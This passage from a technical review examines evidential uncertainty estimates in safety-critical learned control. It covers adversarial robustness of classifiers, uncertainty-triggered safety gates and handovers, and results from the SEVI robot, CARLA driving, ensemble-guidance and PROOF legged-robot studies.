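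They tried to repair the models by adding altered or noisy images to the training set. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause misclassification, made the predicted classes more robust but did not improve the detection of altered images. To check the stability of the familiar-or-foreign decision, they added random noise to each image many times and calculated a radius within which the smoothed decision provably could not change. With standard training and light noise, the posterior network made a correct and provably stable decision for 99.3 per cent of the foreign images but only 23.6 per cent of the familiar ones. The prior network did so for only 3.7 per cent of the foreign images but 83.2 per cent of the familiar ones. Training on noisy images gave the posterior network a better balance, at 93.4 per cent for foreign images and 63.3 per cent for familiar ones,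 but no method did equally well on both.

The four methods did not include an earlier evidential classifier by Şensoy and others (2020), which generates its own unfamiliar images during training. Cerutti and colleagues say it gives excellent uncertainty estimates for adversarial examples on well-known datasets. The negative result may therefore not apply to every evidential method, though a defence that works against one kind of attack may fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

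### Defences since 2025

Recently, Pandey and colleagues attacked evidential classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with several evidence penalty weights, and accuracy still fell as the attacks grew stronger. They also found that the penalty weight, which controls how much evidence a network reports on ordinary images, affects adversarial training and can make it ineffective.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) examine classifiers that may decline to answer when they are uncertain in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They found that several established defences improve accuracy on altered images but worsen the uncertainty ranking, so that a larger share of the remaining errors pass as confident answers. Suppose one network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 altered images and declines to answer on 300 of those, while a second misclassifies 300 and declines on 120 of those. A benchmark that measures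 only accuracy would rank the second network higher, although it is more dangerous because it gives 180 wrong answers without warning, compared with 100 for the first.

Their remedy, evidential adversarial training, first searches for the small change to each training image that most disturbs its Dirichlet parameters. It then penalises the difference between the logarithms of the original and disturbed parameters. If none of these logarithms changes by more than ρ, the total S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these limits allow increases of about 11 per cent in the total and 22 per cent in a probability. Training encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one for a new image.

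Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty on CIFAR-10 than earlier adversarial training methods achieved. Their classifier answers or abstains based on the entropy of its expected probabilities. The result shows that evidential training can help a classifier reject altered images. But because this entropy combines epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, the result doesn't show that the epistemic part identifies them.

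The protection is also limited to small changes of the kind used in training. A sticker on the back of a van may fall outside that limit because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. If the network already mistakes the unaltered van for open road, keeping its evidence stable makes that mistake more likely to persist.

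## What a policy can do with the estimate, and whether it acts more safely

A high uncertainty estimate makes an agent safer only if the agent has a better option than its planned action. The consequences of taking that option unnecessarily must also be tolerable, because some high estimates will be false alarms.

### Four responses

A car that may have misread a stopped van has four main options. The table shows where each can help.

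| Response | Unfamiliar van, clear view | Familiar grey shape in fog | Van missing from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the action, for example by braking | Helps | Helps | Nothing triggers it |
| Give the estimate to the policy as an input | Helps if training included such cases | Helps if training included such cases | The input looks normal |
| Make another observation | Adds little | Helps if the view improves | May reveal the van, but nothing prompts it |
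| Hand over to a person or another policy | Helps if they know the vehicle | Helps if they have a better view | Nothing triggers it |

A gate is a rule that replaces the policy's action when a predicted risk or uncertainty passes a threshold. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one for a robot that manipulates blocks. A learned model predicts where an action will lead, and a safety policy can substitute an action that is both safe and familiar. They also tried a filter with no explicit uncertainty estimate, trained to give low values to actions missing from its data, but its values no longer marked unsafe states reliably. Because that filter also lacked the learned model, the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

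Handing over control works best when the other controller doesn't share the policy's weakness. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to a local electricity network, where a learned policy quickly sets the output of generators and batteries. If the critic's epistemic uncertainty about the policy's action passes a threshold, a more conservative optimisation program takes over. Zhang uses aleatory uncertainty, which comes from ordinary variation in sunshine, prices and demand, to describe operating risk, not to trigger the handover. The uncertainty estimates come from an ensemble or dropout, not an evidential critic.

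This arrangement suits a policy that faces unfamiliar conditions better than one that receives false inputs. Zhang lists falsified meter readings among the dangers, and the optimisation program would presumably use the same readings as the policy.

Other methods use the handover to speed up learning. In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) let an agent follow an existing "oracle" policy when its critic is uncertain, but only during training. They considered evidential regression unsuitable because the targets in reinforcement learning keep changing. Evidential critics have since learned well in games and walking tasks despite the changing targets. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent estimates both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty with an ensemble and uses them to decide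 when to ask an expert for advice.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a car processes 10 frames per second and misperceives one in 1,000. Its gate brakes for 90 per cent of the misperceived frames and 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 frames, the gate catches 90 of the 100 mistakes and raises 999 false alarms. That is about 11 false alarms for every mistake caught, and a false alarm about every 10 seconds. Braking this often endangers the traffic behind the car, and the owner will probably switch the gate off.

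If braking has a loss of C and prevents an accident with a loss of H, the car should brake when the probability of a misperception is above C/H. If the accident is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, that probability is 0.1 per cent. An evidential model outputs a vacuity or a variance instead of this probability, and the scale of that output depends on how the designer trained the model, so someone has to find a threshold by testing the gate on recorded data.

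During learning, false alarms have a further cost. A gate that blocks unfamiliar actions also blocks the experience that would make them familiar.

### The gate in SEVI

SEVI, a system by Shithil and Liu, uses evidential estimates to screen a physical robot's actions. Before each step, the task policy proposes an action, and two evidential critics each predict the risk of a future safety violation and an epistemic variance. SEVI takes the higher of the two risks and the higher of the two variances. If either reaches its threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy learns from the result of whichever action the robot carries out.

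For plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for epistemic variance. The push in the earlier example has a predicted risk of 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 1. The risk is below its threshold but the variance is above its own, so the recovery policy takes over. With ten times the evidence for the mean, the variance would be 0.1 and the robot would push, even though the predicted risk would still be 0.5.

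The gate does not use aleatory uncertainty. If the split were perfect, a familiar but ambiguous scene would have low epistemic variance, so only the risk threshold could stop the robot.

The recovery policy learns from demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safety. They recorded 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the physical one. Training rewards actions with a low predicted risk and keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. The reward leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't favor moving the robot to get a better view or reach a more familiar position. The recovery policy also acts on the same observations as the task policy, so a misleading image may cause errors in both.

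Shithil and Liu set the risk and variance thresholds before online learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Of the pairs they tried, they chose the one that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. The risk and variance thresholds were 0.44 and 0.56 in one simulated task and 0.61 and 0.64 in the other. When they changed both thresholds by 20 per cent, the final success rate changed by less than 9 per cent in every task. They don't report the effect on unsafe events, which the thresholds are meant to prevent. Half the calibration runs were failures, so the thresholds may produce too many false alarms for a robot that rarely fails.

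### Unsafe events during training

In the first simulated task, Block Plucking, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping anything. In Transport Nut, it carries a square nut to a peg. The physical task, USB Insertion, uses a Franka Research 3 arm, which must keep away from parts of a motherboard and not press too hard.

Every recovery-based method used the same recovery policy, so they differ only in how they decide when to intervene. Shithil and Liu trained each method with five random seeds in simulation and in three separate three-hour sessions on the physical robot. They tested the final policies over 20 runs per seed in simulation and 50 runs per session on the robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training, with the final success rate in brackets.

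| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no gate | 298 (63%) | 467 (49%) | 49 (61%) |
| SERL, no gate | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 281 (71%) | 410 (55%) | 37 (70%) |
| Gate with a point-estimate critic | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| Gate with an evidential critic, risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
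| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

Compared with the point-estimate critic, SEVI had 30 per cent fewer unsafe events in Block Plucking, 13 per cent fewer in Transport Nut and 57 per cent fewer in USB Insertion. In USB Insertion, which ran on the physical robot, unsafe events fell from about one every 5 minutes to one every 12. The gate didn't slow learning. In one representative session, SEVI reached a success rate of 84 per cent after 175 minutes, while the point-estimate version reached 69 per cent. SEVI intervened less often as its task policy improved.

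The risk-only row shows that, in simulation, an evidential critic was no better than an ordinary one when its uncertainty estimate was not used, so SEVI's advantage there doesn't come from the evidential loss alone. In Akgül and colleagues' walking-robot experiments, by contrast, much of the gain remained when the agent didn't use its uncertainty estimate.

Across the three tasks, the gate that combined risk and uncertainty had 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than the risk-only gate and 31.1 per cent fewer than the uncertainty-only gate, so uncertainty alone did slightly worse than risk alone. This is plausible, since a robot can have plenty of experience of a dangerous push and therefore low uncertainty about it.

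Shithil and Liu also compared two kinds of recovery on the USB task, one for a robot that has hit something and one for a robot that is stuck. Adding uncertainty to the gate roughly halved unsafe events in both cases, from 32 to 16 and from 33 to 15.

However, the comparison doesn't control for how often each gate intervenes. Adding a second threshold can make the gate intervene more often, which might reduce unsafe events however the extra interventions were chosen. A fair comparison would lower the risk-only threshold until both gates intervened equally often. Shithil and Liu also didn't test an ensemble or dropout gate in closed loop. They compared those methods only on how well they predicted failures in recorded trajectories, so the results don't show that a robot has fewer accidents with an evidential critic than with an ensemble.

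### Detecting failures in changed scenes

For the prediction test, Shithil and Liu changed the simulated scenes by moving the cameras and blocks or misaligning the nut and peg. On the physical robot, they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged cables. They scored each critic by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe trajectories and its accuracy on safe ones. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

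| Critic | Block Plucking, changed | Transport Nut, changed | USB Insertion, changed | Time per decision, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 66% | 49% | 58% | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 69% | 54% | 58% | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 74% | 59% | 64% | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 80% | 65% | 74% | 2.6 ms |

SEVI was the most accurate in all three tasks and about three times as fast as the ensemble on the physical robot. The ensemble is still fast enough for this robot, since it takes only 8 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision. The difference in speed would matter more with larger networks, faster control or a weaker computer.

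Balanced accuracy alone does not show how many failures the critic missed. In the changed USB scenes, SEVI raised no alarm on 91 per cent of safe trajectories but detected only 57 per cent of unsafe ones, even though these scenes were at least seven times as far from the training data as ordinary scenes, measured in the critic's internal features. In Transport Nut, SEVI detected 48 per cent of unsafe trajectories, fewer than dropout's 55 per cent, but dropout raised far more false alarms.

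In the same USB scenes, the risk-only version of the evidential critic raised no alarm on 64 per cent of safe trajectories, compared with 91 per cent for full SEVI. The uncertainty threshold can't explain this improvement, because adding one to a gate with the same critic and risk threshold can only produce more alarms. The two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds or training runs. Until that is clear, we can't use the accuracy figures to judge how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

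### What SEVI tests about the split and about perception

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI's epistemic estimate in a narrow space between two VGA ports, where the USB robot tends to get stuck. They trained critics on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 failed trajectories from there, three critics for each amount, and tested all nine on 50 further trajectories from the same place. Over the 100 steps before the robot got stuck, the average epistemic estimate was highest with 10 per cent of the data and lowest with all of it.

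This is evidence that the estimate isn't arbitrary in practice, even though the loss doesn't determine the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. But the result covers only one failure region, and faster learning could also explain it, as on Meinert and colleagues' cubic curve. To tell these explanations apart, one could add an equally large set of trajectories with random outcomes and check whether the epistemic estimate still falls.

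The unsafe events are weak evidence about misperception. Shithil and Liu tested changed scenes separately from the closed-loop training, so their counts of 35 and 15 unsafe events don't come from sessions designed to confuse the cameras. They also didn't sort the events by cause, and a robot can press too hard while seeing the socket clearly because its policy is still learning. In Block Plucking, the task policy receives the blocks' positions as numbers, so it doesn't need its cameras to find them.

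SEVI's results therefore support the narrower claim that an evidential gate can prevent some of the accidents an inexperienced policy causes. Shithil and Liu don't guarantee zero violations, because the robot learned both its critic and its recovery policy from limited data.

### Drivers that know their map is wrong

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested misperception directly in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* In the CARLA driving simulator, an agent drives 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that brake periodically. It can't steer, and it earns more reward for driving fast without colliding. It sees the road as a small overhead map, and the simulator sometimes deletes vehicles in the agent's lane from this map. The deleted vehicles stay on the road, so the agent can still hit them.

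The experiment has four scenarios, which combine a correct or perturbed map with an agent that either does or doesn't receive a code stating exactly which vehicles are missing. The simulator supplies this code, so it is neither evidential nor an estimate. It represents the best case, an uncertainty method that can recognise every misperception of these kinds. Grabowsky and colleagues trained agents in three of the scenarios and used the fourth, a correct map with the code, only for testing, because the code would never change during training.

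The table shows how often each agent finished the route. The mixed test switches between correct and perturbed maps during the drive. Some percentages are calculated from the differences between agents that Grabowsky and colleagues report.

| Map during the test | Trained on correct maps | Trained on perturbed maps, uninformed | Trained on perturbed maps, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles visible | 85% | 70% | 60% |
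| Nearest car ahead missing | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead missing | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All other vehicles missing | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixed | 0% | 58% | 33% |

The agent trained on correct maps always hit the car in front if that car was missing from its map, usually after about 44 metres. It had not learned in training that an empty map could be wrong. It also drove faster than usual, because the road seemed clear.

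Training on perturbed maps made the uninformed agent defensive. It braked more often in the perturbed tests and kept a larger distance from the car ahead. When every other vehicle was missing for the whole test, it braked on 95 per cent of steps and usually ran out of time. A policy can therefore become more cautious about misperception without any uncertainty estimate, but it is then also cautious when its map is correct.

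The information code was meant to remove this drawback, and it changed the agent's behaviour in the expected direction. In the sample drive that Grabowsky and colleagues describe, the informed agent kept its distance when cars ahead were missing and moved closer when the code indicated a correct map. In the mixed test, it drove about a third faster than the uninformed agent and followed the car ahead at an average distance of 29 metres instead of 38.

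The informed agent finished the route much less often, in 33 per cent of mixed tests compared with 58 per cent. It also earned about 16 per cent less reward, so it did not gain overall by giving up safety for speed. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally finishes faster "while, at the same time, accounting for risks". Their results support the claim about speed, but not the suggestion that the agent handles risks better.

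True information can't harm an ideal learner, which could always ignore it. The poor result must therefore come from how this agent learned, or from chance, since each column describes a single selected policy. The agent's delayed reactions may be one cause. If it moves closer while the map is correct and the car ahead then vanishes from the map, its input shows that a car is missing but not whether that car is braking. The uninformed agent would have kept a larger gap all along.

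The study is a useful, easier test for evidential methods, because the simulator's code supplies a more reliable signal than a real network would. If an agent can't use a perfect signal well, a more accurate uncertainty estimate won't fix the problem.

### An ensemble that overlooks hidden vehicles

The driving study *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, May 2026) found that the uncertainty signal itself failed. Its agent sees only part of the traffic around it, but during training it also learns from a guide that sees everything. An ensemble of five networks predicts the agent's next observation, and the more they disagree, the more closely the agent imitates the guide, so that it gets more help when it is uncertain.

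In the hardest condition, each nearby vehicle had a 50 per cent chance of disappearing from the agent's observation at every step. The networks soon agreed with one another, even though the missing vehicles should have produced plenty of uncertainty, and the guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros in both the networks' inputs and their prediction targets, so they can predict it easily. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness".

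Over three seeds in this condition, the agent with uncertainty-driven guidance had an average return of 89, compared with 106 for constant guidance at a moderate strength. A schedule that reduced the guidance by the same amount at every step, without any uncertainty estimate, averaged 117. Its worst seed scored 103, while the uncertainty-driven agent's worst scored 73. In milder conditions the uncertainty-driven agent did slightly better than the others, but most of the evidence for this comes from a single seed.

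Haklidir suggests training the ensemble to predict the full state of the traffic, including hidden vehicles, but didn't test this. It may not be enough, because if a vehicle's position can't be worked out from what the agent sees, the uncertainty about it is aleatory, and more training examples won't remove it. The five networks learn to minimise squared error, so with enough data they would agree again, all predicting the same average position. A network that also predicts the spread of possible positions would be more promising, because the predicted spread would stay large however much data the network had.

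An evidential critic that receives the same observations would face the same problem, like the critic that was given an empty map.

### A robot that stops using its camera

The most successful test of a response to bad perception is *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to cross rough ground with a depth camera and, when the camera's images are unusable, to walk using proprioception instead, which is its sense of its own joints and movement.

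A teacher policy first learns in simulation from an accurate map of the terrain. On ordinary terrain, the simulator hides the map in 40 per cent of episodes, so the teacher also learns to walk blind. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from depth images. The simulator sometimes blocks the whole image, covers parts of it with rectangles or adds strong noise, and at those moments the student learns to copy the teacher's blind walking.

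The student predicts the terrain features that the teacher would have used, with a variance for each. A gate receives the predictions, their variances and the robot's proprioception, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The policy stops using the camera when the score falls below 0.5 and starts using it again only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the robot from switching back and forth.

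Wang and colleagues regard the variance as a sign of epistemic unreliability, but it isn't evidential, and much of it is aleatory by the definitions used here. For example, it rises when the robot jumps over a gap and the edge leaves the camera's view, and more training wouldn't make the edge visible. Wang and colleagues also say the variance isn't a calibrated probability of error. Its usefulness doesn't depend on correctly separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty, because the sensible response to an unusable image is the same whatever the cause.

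They compared three policies on five kinds of ordinary terrain in simulation, with strongly corrupted images. The table shows the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Policy | Rough flat | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never learned to walk blind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind walking, but no variance or gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
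| PROOF | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Learning what to do without the camera is enough to raise the average success rate from 0 to about 85 per cent, and the variance and gate add another 14 points. Wang and colleagues removed the variance and the gate together, so the result doesn't show how much the variance contributed. The gate might have done nearly as well without the variance, since it learned from images the simulator had labelled as clean or corrupted.

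Those labels also limit what the gate can detect. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, it missed 3 per cent of corrupted moments when the corruption was a type used in training, but 24 per cent when the images had stripes or patches like reflections. The false alarm rate was below half a per cent in both tests and on clean images during jumps and climbs, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

Wang and colleagues tested the physical robot by covering its camera, shining a torch at it, waving a mirror in front of it and corrupting its images in software. They ran five trials for each combination of disturbance, speed and terrain, and the robot walked normally in 173 of the 180 trials. Five of the seven failures happened on stairs with heavy motion blur.

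The blind policy works because the robot can sense ordinary ground and stairs through its legs. It can't sense the far side of a gap that way, so Wang and colleagues left jumping out of the corruption tests. A car that stops relying on its camera has no comparable way to sense the road ahead, so it needs another sensor or enough room to stop.
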